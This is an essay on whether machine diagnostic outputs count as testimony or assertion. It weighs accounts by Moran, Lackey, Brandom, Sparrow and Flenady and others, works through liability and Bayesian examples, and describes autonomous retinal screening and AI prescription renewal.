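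According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some philosophers deny that an assurance like Frost's is simply one more piece of evidence, because evidence counts whether or not anyone intends it to. A fingerprint you left by accident still shows that you were in the shop, but you can't assure anyone by accident. Moran adds that we usually distrust evidence when we learn that someone planted it to make us believe something. Speakers always intend to make us believe something, yet we don't distrust what they say for that reason.

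The second argument is weak. As Graham points out, the examples that make planted evidence look fraudulent involve someone who wants to deceive us. A teacher who stains a slide so that her students will see the bacteria has also produced evidence deliberately, and the students would be foolish to discount it. The first argument does establish a difference between an assurance and a fingerprint, but a thing can depend on someone's intentions and still be evidence, as a wedding ring does.

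### When the speaker is unreliable

A guarantee from a liar or a fool doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey has pressed this difficulty hardest, using an example that Schmitt quotes in *The Assurance View of Testimony*. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Earl overhears, and he knows as much about Ben's reliability as Kate does. Ben has assured only Kate, but it's hard to see why her belief should be any better founded than Earl's.

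Defenders can reply that Kate, unlike Earl, may resent Ben in a special way if he turns out to be untrustworthy, because he gave her his word. Schmitt grants this but thinks it is beside the point. If someone threatened to hurt Kate for trusting Ben, she would have a reason not to trust him, but no reason to think that the affair wasn't happening. A reason that a threat can outweigh is a reason for acting, and Schmitt argues that accepting an invitation to trust gives only reasons for acting.

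Schmitt also doubts that giving an assurance is much like making a promise. A half-hearted promise is as binding as an emphatic one, but a half-hearted assurance gives a weaker reason to believe. Another difference matters for doctors. Someone who promises a lift can make his words true by turning up with the car, while a doctor who assures a patient that her retina is healthy can do nothing to make that true.

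Moran answers the problem of unreliable speakers in two stages. The speaker's assurance makes the words a reason for belief, and the speaker's sincerity and care then determine whether the reason is a good one. In his example, someone says "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", and you can't sensibly ask whether the speaker is reliable about Spanish weather until you know whether it was a report or a line from a song. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Lackey objects that once the speaker also has to be reliable, it is no longer clear what the assurance contributes. Moran's example shows that we have to know which act someone is performing before we assess their words, but it doesn't show that taking responsibility makes the words better supported, because a plain report with no guarantee can also be distinguished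 from a line in a song.

Hinchman (2014) later conceded part of the criticism in *Assurance and Warrant*, saying that earlier versions of the view made it natural to suspect that the personal element was "merely psychological". Nickel draws on Hinchman's later work to give a more promising account of what the speaker contributes. Suppose Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and he could read Serena's mind and learn that she thinks they are. This might not settle the matter for him, because he has just had food poisoning and his standards are stricter than hers. If she knows this and tells him that they're safe, she takes responsibility for meeting his standards. Doctors do something similar when they require more certainty before telling a pilot that his heart is sound than before telling a librarian. The speaker does contribute to knowledge in this way, but an eavesdropper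 who shared Henrik's standards could benefit too.

The case of Diederik Stapel, which Nickel also discusses, separates the two things an assurance might provide. In 2011 it emerged that Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who knew nothing of the fraud had taken his word about their joint studies. His word gave them every right to reproach him, but it hadn't made the data real. Lackey and Schmitt therefore have the stronger argument about truth, while the defenders are more convincing about what speakers owe to the people they have told.

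### The same 50%

To hold the evidence fixed, suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have diabetic eye disease, and that an ophthalmologist and a device each examine photographs of the patients' retinas. Both have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning they report the disease in 90% of the patients who have it, and a specificity of 90%, meaning they clear 90% of those who don't.

Of every 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them get a positive finding. The other 900 are healthy, but 10% of them, another 90, get a positive finding by mistake. Of the 180 patients with positive findings, half are ill. In symbols:

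P(disease | positive) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The formula has no term for who made the finding. If the patient knows nothing else relevant, she should be 50% confident that she is ill, whether the finding came from the doctor or the device. Her daughter, who overheard the news, should be 50% confident too.

The patient's grounds for complaint can still differ. If the doctor told her "You have diabetic eye disease" when the odds were even, she could fairly complain that the doctor wasn't justified in saying so, even if she turned out to have the disease. A careful doctor would say that the image looks suspicious and order another test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, a second positive finding would raise the probability to 90%, and the doctor might then be willing to tell her that she is ill. The device prints "positive"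 in both situations. The patient may complain to the clinic that the word misled her, but whether the device itself has told her anything depends on whether a machine can make assertions.

When her brother doubts the diagnosis, she can also send him to the doctor, who has to defend the claim that this patient is ill. If the diagnosis came only from the device, its maker can defend the error rates, which is a claim about patients in general. It is less clear whether the daughter can pass on challenges too. Nickel cites some experimental evidence that people don't ordinarily let eavesdroppers pass a challenge back to the speaker, but suggests that privacy may explain this, since it is rude to demand that people justify remarks they didn't address to you.

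The right to ask for reasons is only as useful as the reasons the speaker can give. The philosopher Joshua Anderson discusses a case of Lackey's in which an oncologist, Matilda, tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is true, but Matilda is relying entirely on the word of Nancy, a competent medical student training in oncology at her hospital. Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't have asserted the diagnosis, even though she knew it. Derek can reasonably expect his oncologist to explain it, and Matilda can only tell him that Nancy said so. An ophthalmologist who merely read out the device's result would be in much the same position. She would have put her name to the finding and would be responsible for it, but she wouldn't be able to explain it very well.

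### Liability as evidence

People who hold the instrumental view can accept all these differences and still object that the example holds the probabilities fixed. They will say that in real life a person who has to answer for a finding takes more care over it, so accountability changes the probability. Schmitt, who rejects the assurance view, argues more modestly that a speaker's willingness to take responsibility weakly indicates confidence, which weakly indicates truth.

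Graham offers an analogy with speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but because they can, every driver has a reason to expect that most cars won't go far over the limit. Similarly, if a doctor wants to avoid complaints, the patient's right to complain gives her daughter, overhearing from the corridor, as much reason to believe the doctor as the patient has. Graham reads Moran as agreeing that the addressee and the overhearer get the same reason, although many philosophers had thought Moran denied it. On this reading, the eavesdropper is no longer a problem, but the special reason that an assurance gives is hard to tell apart from evidence.

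The effect of liability on the probability depends on how liability changes the doctor's behaviour. The figures below are invented, and again 10% of the patients have the disease.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of disease after a positive finding | Chance of disease after a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original doctor or device | 90% | 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Liability makes the doctor more careful | 95% | 95% | 68% | 0.6% |
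| Liability makes the doctor afraid of missing disease | 98% | 80% | 35% | 0.3% |

In the second row, the threat of a lawsuit makes every finding more reliable. In the third, the doctor notices that patients sue over missed disease more often than over false alarms, so she reports anything doubtful as positive. This makes her negative findings more reliable but her positive ones less so. A patient who assumed a positive finding was right because the doctor could be sued would be wrong nearly two times out of three.

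A patient can also easily count liability twice. If researchers measured the doctor's 90% while she was seeing patients whom she could harm and who could sue her, the figure already reflects any extra care she took to avoid a lawsuit. Learning that she is liable should then leave the patient's confidence at 50%. Liability is most informative when the doctor's track record is unknown, as when a patient has moved to a new town and has to rely on an unfamiliar doctor. Even then, its value depends on what the doctor risks by signing. A cardiologist who confirms ECGs without looking is liable for each of them, but if errors rarely come to light, that liability is weak evidence that the readings are correct. Experiments can test whether people in fact give more credence to a finding with a doctor's name on it.

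Suppose a patient believes her doctor only because doctors who can be sued are usually right. Hinchman would say that she has declined the invitation to trust and used the doctor as a well-calibrated instrument. The doctor might feel slighted, but the patient would still be entitled to an explanation, because being told gives her that right whether or not she trusts the doctor.

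## The trained parrot: can something that cannot be held responsible make a judgment?

A patient who believes her doctor only because of the doctor's track record is using the doctor as an instrument. The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains what a doctor can do that an instrument can't by comparing a person with a parrot. The parrot has learned to reliably squawk "Rawk! That is red!" at red things. A person with good eyesight says "That is red" on the same occasions. Yet Brandom thinks the parrot functions "at most as a measuring instrument" (quoted in Sparrow and Flenady, 2025, *The Testimony Gap*), while the person has described what she sees.

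His reason is that meaning the words requires grasping what follows from them. A person who calls a thing red has to accept that it is coloured, and has to give up the claim if the thing turns out to be green. The parrot responds to red things but has no concept of red, so it does neither. What follows from a claim also includes actions. In another of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child can't really mean the words, because he doesn't grasp what he should do if they are true.

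An ECG machine that prints "Inferior infarct" is like the parrot because it prints the words whenever the tracing has certain features. A cardiologist who writes the same words has to accept that some of the patient's heart muscle has died, that the patient should be told, and that anyone who calls the heart undamaged is wrong.

Language models are a harder case because they can follow many of these connections. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and not green, but argue that it couldn't stop at a red light and that nobody could hold it responsible for failing to. The point about traffic lights is weaker now that driverless cars stop at them. That leaves the point about responsibility, which is central to Brandom's account of judgment.

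### Staking something on a claim

Peirce thought the nature of assertion was easiest to see in a very formal case, such as swearing an affidavit. The witness goes before a magistrate and swears a statement that will bring "evil consequences" on him if it is untrue. According to Shapiro, in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Peirce held that in every assertion the speaker voluntarily makes himself liable to a penalty if the claim is false. In ordinary conversation the penalty is unwritten, but a speaker who turns out to be wrong loses some of his reputation for telling the truth.

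This idea explains why an assertion normally expresses belief and gives listeners some reason to agree, since people seldom risk their reputations on things they don't believe. It also explains why speakers can withdraw a claim, because doing so ends the risk. But Peirce saw that risk alone doesn't make an assertion. Someone who bets on a proposition also stands to lose if it is false, but he isn't trying to give anyone a reason to believe it.

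Shapiro raises the further problem that liability doesn't by itself bring answerability. Suppose a detective declares, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty." A colleague asks for the evidence, and he answers, "Just wait and you'll see." This is annoying, but he has kept to his terms. If he had asserted that Smith was guilty, he would have owed his colleague some evidence.

Brandom starts from answerability instead. On his account, someone who asserts a claim entitles other people to repeat it and to refer doubters to her. She also takes on a duty to justify the claim when someone properly challenges it. She can do this by citing other claims that support it, saying that she observed it herself, or naming someone else who told her. If she has no answer, she should withdraw it. For example, an ophthalmologist who reports diabetic eye disease can point to the haemorrhages in the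 image. If a colleague shows that the image came from another patient, she has to withdraw the report. A family doctor who repeated her finding in a letter to an employer can then no longer defend the letter by citing her.

Brandom's favourite model for this is the common-law judge, who decides what a legal rule requires in a particular case. A judge who departs from precedent must justify the departure to later judges, who may treat the decision as a mistake if the reasons are poor. Brandom thinks someone who says that a light is red is in a similar position, although few people will ask for the reasons.

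Marsili argues in *The definition of assertion* that asserting requires both liability (being open to blame if the claim is false) and answerability (having to support it if challenged), because a speaker can have either one without asserting anything. A man at a staff dinner says of two missing colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together", though he knows the real reason they are absent. The others can fairly blame him when the truth comes out, but they can't demand proof of something he offered as a guess. A competitive debater has to give reasons for the motion, but nobody blames her if it is false. Similarly, a doctor who says "My guess is a clot" in the corridor hasn't given the patient a diagnosis, and neither has one who agrees to argue against the leading diagnosis at a case conference.

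### The argument for a testimony gap

Most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, think that few of them have noticed what follows if Brandom is right. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To assert or judge that something is so is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
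2. Machines cannot be responsible for anything.
3. Therefore machines cannot assert or judge anything.
4. A statement that nobody has asserted gives us no reason to believe it.
5. Therefore a machine's output gives us no reason to believe it until a person vouches for it.

They call the result a testimony gap, by analogy with the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. They think the two gaps are often the same. Critics of autonomous weapons object to machines that decide whom to kill. But if the software only produced a list of targets, and soldiers routinely attacked everyone on it, this would be just as troubling, because people would still be treating the machine's output as a sufficient reason to kill.

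Sparrow and Flenady think we overlook the gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for a machine before we use it. In their view, a nurse who reads a thermometer is relying on the people who made and tested it, though she seems to be relying on the thermometer itself.

A person who vouches for a machine must be rational, suitably qualified and suitably placed, and the wider community decides who meets that description. Usually she needs some way of telling whether the machine is working properly. She must also be able to give and assess reasons, and the evidence that she can is largely social, such as membership of a professional body or a history of sound judgment. She doesn't need a complete explanation of how the machine works. A cardiologist could therefore vouch for an ECG program without having read its code, if she had compared its readings with her own for years and her colleagues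 thought her a good judge of tracings.

Technical experts' judgment isn't final either. If police use a program to decide whom to arrest in a neighbourhood they have long policed too heavily, an engineer can testify that the program works reliably. Sparrow and Flenady say the community must still ask what the arrests are for and how the police have behaved in the past. They also warn that it would be unjust to fill the gap in responsibility by making someone answer for outputs he can't check or doesn't want to vouch for.

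In their view, even a well-qualified person can't close the gap, only hide it. If someone disputes a diagnosis that a doctor took from a colleague, she can refer the critic to the colleague, who then has to defend it. If she took it from a program, she can say "the machine said so", but that excuses her without justifying the diagnosis. She could justify it by explaining why she thinks the program is reliable, but the program will never take over the duty to answer for it.

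Their other reason for thinking the gap permanent is that a community may always discover that it was irresponsible to trust a certain kind of output, much as later judges may overturn a precedent. This is true, but it applies to people as well as machines. Physicians vouched for bloodletting for centuries, and their word on it turned out to be unreliable. So only the duty that cannot be passed on distinguishes a program from a colleague.

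### Does asserting require responsibility?

The philosopher Peter Pagin argues that commitment accounts confuse making a claim with accepting the duties that come with it. If asserting only meant accepting those duties, people could assert things by announcing that they accept them. Marsili gives the example of someone who says, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." The speaker has agreed to defend the proposition and to accept criticism if it is false, but doesn't seem to have claimed that Socrates never existed. The speaker could add, without contradiction, that Socrates did exist.

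Marsili broadly shares this intuition and repairs the definition by adding a condition. To assert a proposition, one must also present it as true, so that the act itself is mistaken if the proposition is false. Shapiro instead questions whether the announcement does everything an assertion does. A spokesperson could sign a contract to defend the claim that a rumour is false against any challenge, and even add that readers may cite the contract as their authority. Shapiro doubts that saying so would give them that authority.

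Pagin's example doesn't refute Sparrow and Flenady's argument. Their argument requires responsibility to be necessary for asserting, and the example shows at most that it isn't sufficient. The example is a bigger problem for their account of vouching, in which a person turns an output into a judgment by accepting responsibility for it. A hospital's insurer could agree to defend all of a program's findings in court and pay for the mistakes, but it wouldn't have diagnosed anyone. Whoever vouches for a finding must also present it as true, as a cardiologist does when she signs an ECG report, even if she hasn't looked at the tracing.

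Some examples suggest that responsibility isn't necessary either. Shapiro discusses an employee who tells a co-worker that layoffs are about two weeks away and apologises for not going into it. He refuses in advance to defend the claim, but he still seems to have made it. Brandom calls such cases "bare assertions" and replies that the employee has the usual duty to defend what he says and is shirking it. A few people can do that, but if everyone did, nobody could rely on anyone's word. This reply works for the employee, because people who shirk a duty still have it, but it doesn't apply to a machine, which on Sparrow and Flenady's view never had the duty.

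Other philosophers define assertion without mentioning any duty to the audience. Timothy Williamson defines it as the act governed by the rule that one must assert only what one knows. Bernard Williams ties it to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. On such definitions, whether a machine can assert depends on whether it can know, believe or decide. A machine that could do these things might count as asserting even if nobody could blame it.

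Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker disagree, in a passage Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. They argue that ChatGPT cannot assert under any such rule, because Williamson himself describes asserting as taking on responsibility for the truth of what one says. But Shapiro explains that Williamson means only that an assertion is incorrect if the speaker lacks the knowledge. An act can be incorrect even if nobody is liable for it, as when a faulty chess program moves a rook diagonally. The claim that all judgments need a responsible author therefore depends on the case for commitment accounts, which philosophers of language have not settled.

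Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that current language models can assert, but for reasons to do with respect. When one person successfully tells another something, she takes account of what he wants to find out and tries to get it right for him, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. People in a joint undertaking owe this respect to anyone who shows it to them, and they are "mooching" if they don't return it. Almotahari argues that we don't owe language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and that nothing can assert without being able to show it.

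Defenders of machine speech sometimes claim only that machines make "quasi-assertions". They point out that travellers learn just as much from an airport announcement when a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion doesn't depend on cooperation, travellers are learning in a different way, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock. This seems right about airports. The argument from what we owe is less secure, because someone convinced that a model did try to get things right for its users might conclude that we owe it some respect after all.

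### Does responsibility require remorse, or a body?

Sparrow has long argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse. We tell remorse from irritation at the consequences by a person's face and tone of voice. With a machine that looks like a filing cabinet, nothing would count as seeing the difference, so it makes no sense to say that the machine is sorry or that we have succeeded in punishing it.

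Many readers will doubt this. Patients hold a radiologist responsible for her report even if she reads their scans in another city and they never see her. Sparrow could reply that they might meet her one day and would then know how to read her face. Sparrow and Flenady admit that the account is controversial, but say that their argument doesn't need it, since any other reason for denying that machines are responsible would do.

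An argument that machines can't make judgments because they can't be responsible has to use "responsible" in the same sense throughout. Brandom requires people who make judgments to be answerable for them, which means owing others reasons. Remorse and punishment concern blame, and a judge can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. A proof that machines can't deserve punishment therefore wouldn't settle whether a machine could owe somebody reasons.

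Sparrow and Flenady's best reply is that something owes reasons only if we could blame it for withholding them. This is somewhat convincing, because a language model can give reasons on request but doesn't seem to have a duty to. If it returns an error message instead, it hasn't wronged the patient, although the clinic may have.

Drawing on Brandom, Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a model can't become answerable by becoming more capable, because being answerable is a position that people recognise within a shared practice, not an ability. On this view, MAI-DxO's high scores have no bearing on whether it makes judgments. But Fenoglio leaves open whether people could one day build institutions in which an artificial system held such a position. Sparrow's account of remorse seems to exclude this for anything with an inscrutable body, yet the law attributes statements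 to companies, which have no faces.

### Is an output worthless until someone vouches for it?

Sparrow and Flenady write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them. But in a footnote they cite, Brandom allows that anyone who hears the parrot may infer that something red is in front of it, because its squawks reliably coincide with red things. A photocell's response supports a similar inference about light.

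The same holds for the retinal device in the earlier example. A positive finding raised a patient's probability of illness from 10% to 50% because of the device's error rates, and would have done so even if no one had vouched for the result.

Sparrow and Flenady can reply that somebody had to measure those error rates, and that the patient is relying on that person's word. This is often true, but a doctor who has checked the device against her own examinations for years relies on nobody's word about it. Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can form beliefs in this way, and add that those people are responsible for doing so. But people who infer a fire from smoke are also responsible for their belief, and nobody would call smoke worthless as evidence.

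Brandom thinks that a human report still offers something extra. When a person says that a thing is red, we can use what he says as a premise, but with the parrot we can use only the fact that it squawked. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because once you have concluded from the squawk that the thing is red, you can also conclude that it is coloured and isn't green. But if someone suggests that the parrot was looking at a white card under a red lamp, you have to answer that objection yourself. If a person had told you, you could have referred it to him.

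The argument is more convincing without the claim about evidence. In that version, machines provide evidence but not testimony, and whoever draws a conclusion from the evidence makes the judgment. An emergency doctor who starts treatment because of an unconfirmed ECG printout has good reason to act. She has also judged that the patient may well be having a heart attack, and she must defend that judgment if it turns out to be wrong.

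### Speaking on someone else's behalf

People often make statements that count as somebody else's. A city council's spokesperson can announce that the council approves the money for a new bus station, even if she voted against it. In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) argue that a machine could be a proxy in the same way.

Green and Michel begin with simpler devices. Doorbells and ECG machines signal, in the sense that people designed them to convey information, much as some tree frogs evolved bright skin that conveys that they are poisonous. When a device is designed to convey the information in the sentences it produces, they call this verbal signalling, which is not yet a speech act.

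Green and Michel then imagine an automated letter from a German municipality. A camera has recorded a car at 100 km/h where the limit is 80, and a computer sends the driver a demand for 50 euros, "valid without signature". The municipality had already committed to fining anyone who drove at that speed, and the letter carries out that commitment. They doubt that such a simple system asserts anything, because it has no objectives of its own.

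Their more advanced machine, RobotCop, patrols the hard shoulder and stops speeding drivers. It asks them about the circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argued that the best explanation of its behaviour would mention beliefs and objectives, though not consciousness. As long as it kept within the police department's commitments, it could make statements, give warnings and make demands on the department's behalf. They claimed only that such a machine was technologically possible. The department would remain responsible, as Nickel had argued in 2013 about computer speech in general.

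The proposal suits fines better than diagnoses. A municipality can set the fine for each speed in advance. A clinic can decide in advance that a certain score counts as a positive screening result, but it can't decide in advance whether a patient is ill. If the program is to diagnose on the clinic's behalf, the clinic has to entrust it with determining whether the patient is ill as well as announcing the result.

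We also need to know whose proxy the program is. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026) cites Arora, along with Green and Michel, for the view that an output may be a proxy assertion when people have properly authorised or adopted it. Those people could work for the program's maker or for the clinic that uses it. The difference matters to the patient because the maker knows the program's error rates and the clinic knows her medical history.

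Human proxies also bear some responsibility. Garcia-Godinez asks how proxies and those they represent should share it, and discusses examples such as a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. A foreperson who deliberately announced the wrong verdict would have to answer for that herself. If a program garbles a clinic's finding, the program can't bear any of the responsibility, so the clinic bears all of it.

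Löhr doubts that anyone behind the machine can take on all of this responsibility. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If you order chocolate through it and socks arrive, Amazon owes you an apology. But if you ask it to turn on the oven at six and come home to a cold dinner, Amazon can reply that the device is working as advertised and still has to learn your habits. Amazon also won't apologise each time the assistant wrongly tells you that the sun is shining. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap", because a person who told us something false would owe us in particular an apology or an excuse, but here nobody does.

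Löhr thinks we face a dilemma. We can either broaden our idea of responsibility to include chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. He finds the first option more attractive.

The objection is less convincing in medicine. A clinic could hardly tell a patient who had lost her sight that its program was still learning. It chose to use the program on her, so it owes her an explanation. Doctors also have language for what such programs do. They say that a scan "showed" a tumour or that a test "came back positive" without supposing that a machine has told them anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes chatbots' speech as a kind of make-believe. A person might treat a chatbot's promises that way, but someone deciding whether to have laser treatment needs to know whether the finding is real.

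### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They include the second condition because they regard assertion as a social practice with norms. A language model that has had only its initial training on text fails the first condition. A model that developers have trained further to give correct or well-grounded answers may meet the first condition, but it still fails the second.

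Löhr quotes Butlin and Viebahn's reasoning about two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Sanctions might require that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can give a chatbot low ratings, and its developers can use the ratings to train it. But Butlin and Viebahn say a low rating isn't bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests.

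This is less demanding than Sparrow's requirement of remorse, since a being could have interests without feeling sorry for anything. It may still be too demanding, because a dying man who names his attacker has very little to lose but has certainly asserted something. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that it would be bad for him if people remembered him as a liar, or that he belongs to a community whose members can generally sanction one another. The second answer is safer, but it makes the capacity for sanctions a feature of the practice more than of each speaker.

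In the talk abstract *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili proposes to stop looking for a single answer to whether language models make assertions. Different theories set different requirements for assertion, and the models' outputs meet them to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't. Green and Michel reject a similar suggestion because they think that asserting and promising don't come in degrees. A pluralist can reply that the word "assert" covers several things, each of which a program may or may not do. This clarifies the philosophical dispute, but a benefits office still has to either accept or reject a program's diagnosis, even if the program asserts it only in some senses.

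### Certificates instead of signatures

Jülich asks when machines are entitled to sound as if they are asserting something, and leaves open whether they can assert at all. On high-stakes subjects, including health, he argues that a program may say a plain yes or no only if it produces a certificate that sets out its grounds, that auditors can check, and that the people affected can contest. Otherwise the program must answer "Undetermined". The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it.

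In the simplest case, a program calculates a score and compares it with a threshold, *t*. The certificate establishes that the score lies between a lower bound, *l*, and an upper bound, *u*. The rule is then:

- if *l* ≥ *t*, the program may say yes;
- if *u* < *t*, it may say no;
- in every other case, it must say "Undetermined".

Jülich's main example is a fictional politician accused of corruption. The official standard requires, among other things, that he received a benefit worth at least $500,000. Early records put its value between $300,000 and $800,000, so the program is not allowed to report whether he meets that requirement. New records then put the value between $760,000 and $840,000, and a congressional committee publishes the missing evidence that he received the money in exchange for favours. The program may now report that he meets the standard for serious corruption. A citizen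 who accepts all this can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold and why.

Jülich also proves that a program that answered yes or no in every case, always with a sound certificate, would amount to a method for deciding every such case. For many questions nobody has such a method, so the program's designers must let it abstain, let it give answers without proper grounds, or exclude the difficult cases.

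Under this rule, a retinal program with a threshold of 0.70 could not give a diagnosis if the score could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78, even if the program was right about 90% of patients. It also could not call the retina healthy merely because it had failed to establish disease. A score somewhere between 0.74 and 0.78 would clear the threshold, but the certificate would also need grounds for connecting that score with this patient's retina, and a clinical trial supplies grounds about patients in general. If the program marked haemorrhages that an ophthalmologist could check, that would come closer to what Jülich wants.

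A signature is supposed to provide both grounds for a judgment and someone to take responsibility for it. The proposal separates the two, because a certificate provides only the grounds. They can also separate when a careless cardiologist signs, taking responsibility for a judgment without having grounds for it. Jülich demands more of machines than of journalists and experts because we can usually identify human speakers and make them answer afterwards. That reason is somewhat weaker if a person or an organisation has already agreed to answer for the machine.

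### What each account implies for a diagnosis

Suppose that a program has just displayed the sentence "You have diabetic eye disease" to a patient, and no clinician has looked at her images. The accounts describe her situation differently:

| Account | What has happened | Who owes her an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and Flenady | Nobody has diagnosed her, unless a suitable person has vouched for the program | Whoever vouches |
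| Green and Michel | A simple program has signalled the disease; a sophisticated one may have stated it for the clinic | The clinic, if the program was its proxy |
| Löhr | Either the program has told her she is ill, or nobody has told her anything | The program, if we broaden our idea of responsibility |
| Butlin and Viebahn | The output may describe her retina, but the program has asserted nothing | A person, if the output is that person's proxy assertion |
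| Marsili | The program has asserted it in some senses and not in others | The answer varies with the sense |
| Jülich | The program was entitled to say it only if it had a certificate | The institutions that set the standard, for the standard; the certificate itself names no one |

Several of these accounts allow a person or an organisation to answer for the program without requiring them to do so separately for each patient. A clinic could vouch once for all the program's future findings about retinas, or an ophthalmologist could vouch for each finding after examining the images. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, either might be enough to turn the output into a judgment, although only the ophthalmologist could tell the patient what in her images shows the disease.

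## An eye test and a prescription service for which the company takes the liability

Organisations that answer in advance for all of a program's findings now exist in practice as well as in a philosopher's example. One American company offers a service that looks for diabetic eye disease, and another offers one that renews prescriptions. In these services, either no clinician reviews the case or none will once a trial period ends. Both companies say they carry malpractice insurance for the machine.

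### An eye test without an eye doctor

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, is a program that tests for diabetic retinopathy in family doctors' clinics and other places that have no eye specialist. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, is an Iowa company founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff. A staff member photographs each of the patient's retinas twice, once centred on the area of sharpest vision and once on the optic nerve. The software prompts the staff member to retake any photograph that is too poor to read. Within minutes it reports either that the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she doesn't and should take the test again in 12 months.

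The FDA authorised the program in April 2018, for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first device that the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff and four colleagues published that year. They recruited 900 people at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after four hours' training. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin then judged separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. Complete results were available for 819 people:

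| | Specialists found the disease | Specialists did not |
|---|---|---|
| Program positive | 173 | 65 |
| Program negative | 25 | 556 |

The program caught 87% of the people who had the disease and cleared 90% of those who didn't, which beat the targets the company had agreed with the FDA. These figures are for a program from 2018 and are little evidence of what image-reading software can do now.

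Patients depend more on the program when the result is negative. After a positive result, an eye specialist examines the patient and makes her own diagnosis, so the 65 false alarms would each have led to an unnecessary visit. After a negative result, usually nobody looks again for a year. Outside a trial, the 25 people whose disease the program missed would have gone home believing that their eyes were fine, though no doctor had told them so. If anyone had judged their retinas to be healthy enough, it would have been the company or its program.

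American health care already treats the result as an eye examination. The test has had its own billing code since 2021, and its result counts as the patient's yearly eye check under the main quality measure for health plans. The FDA has also authorised rival programs, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Use grew slowly at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for tests of this kind, although roughly 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes.

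The main argument for the test is that many patients never get to a specialist. Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested the program in a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, who were below the age for which the FDA had authorised it. Everyone who was offered the test during an ordinary clinic visit completed an eye exam within six months. In the comparison group, which received a referral to an eye doctor and some advice, 22% did. The other 78% had no signed report to rely on.

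### Why the maker should pay

Abràmoff has argued for years that whoever makes an autonomous program must accept liability for its errors. He set out the case with Danny Tobey and Danton Char in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020). With decision support, the doctor should answer for the diagnosis. But a family doctor uses LumineticsCore because she can't read retinal images herself. It would be unfair to make her liable for a finding she can't check, and sensible doctors would refuse to use the program on those terms. The maker designed the program, tested it and knows its error rates, so the maker should be liable, provided the clinic has used it properly and for the intended patients.

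The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, adopted much the same position in 2019. Its policy is that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk of misdiagnosis, and must accept liability for it and carry suitable insurance.

Both parties gain from this rule. Abràmoff owns part of the company, and a promise to bear liability helps to sell the program to nervous clinics. Patients would otherwise sue the AMA's members. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and manufacturers rarely ask for more liability. But a clinic may still have to pay for any resulting harm if it goes outside the program's instructions, for example by testing a patient who already has blurred vision.

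Liability for malpractice doesn't cover every mistake. A doctor who misses a disease owes damages only if she was careless, and many missed diagnoses are nobody's fault. A program that catches 87% of cases will miss 13% even when it works exactly as its maker described, so any carelessness must lie in how the company designed, tested or monitored it. A patient who lost her sight would have to show that the company was careless in one of these ways, or that the product was defective. If she can't, the company may owe her nothing even though it accepted full liability. A fund that paid every patient whose disease the program missed would be simpler and more generous, but it would compensate people for bad luck as well as for bad judgments.

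### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Renewing a prescription is more an exercise of power than a finding, because it authorises a pharmacist to hand over a drug. In January 2026 Utah began letting a program renew prescriptions. The program belongs to Doctronic, which offers medical advice through an AI chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the program the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. In the same announcement, the state senator who sponsored the underlying law said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

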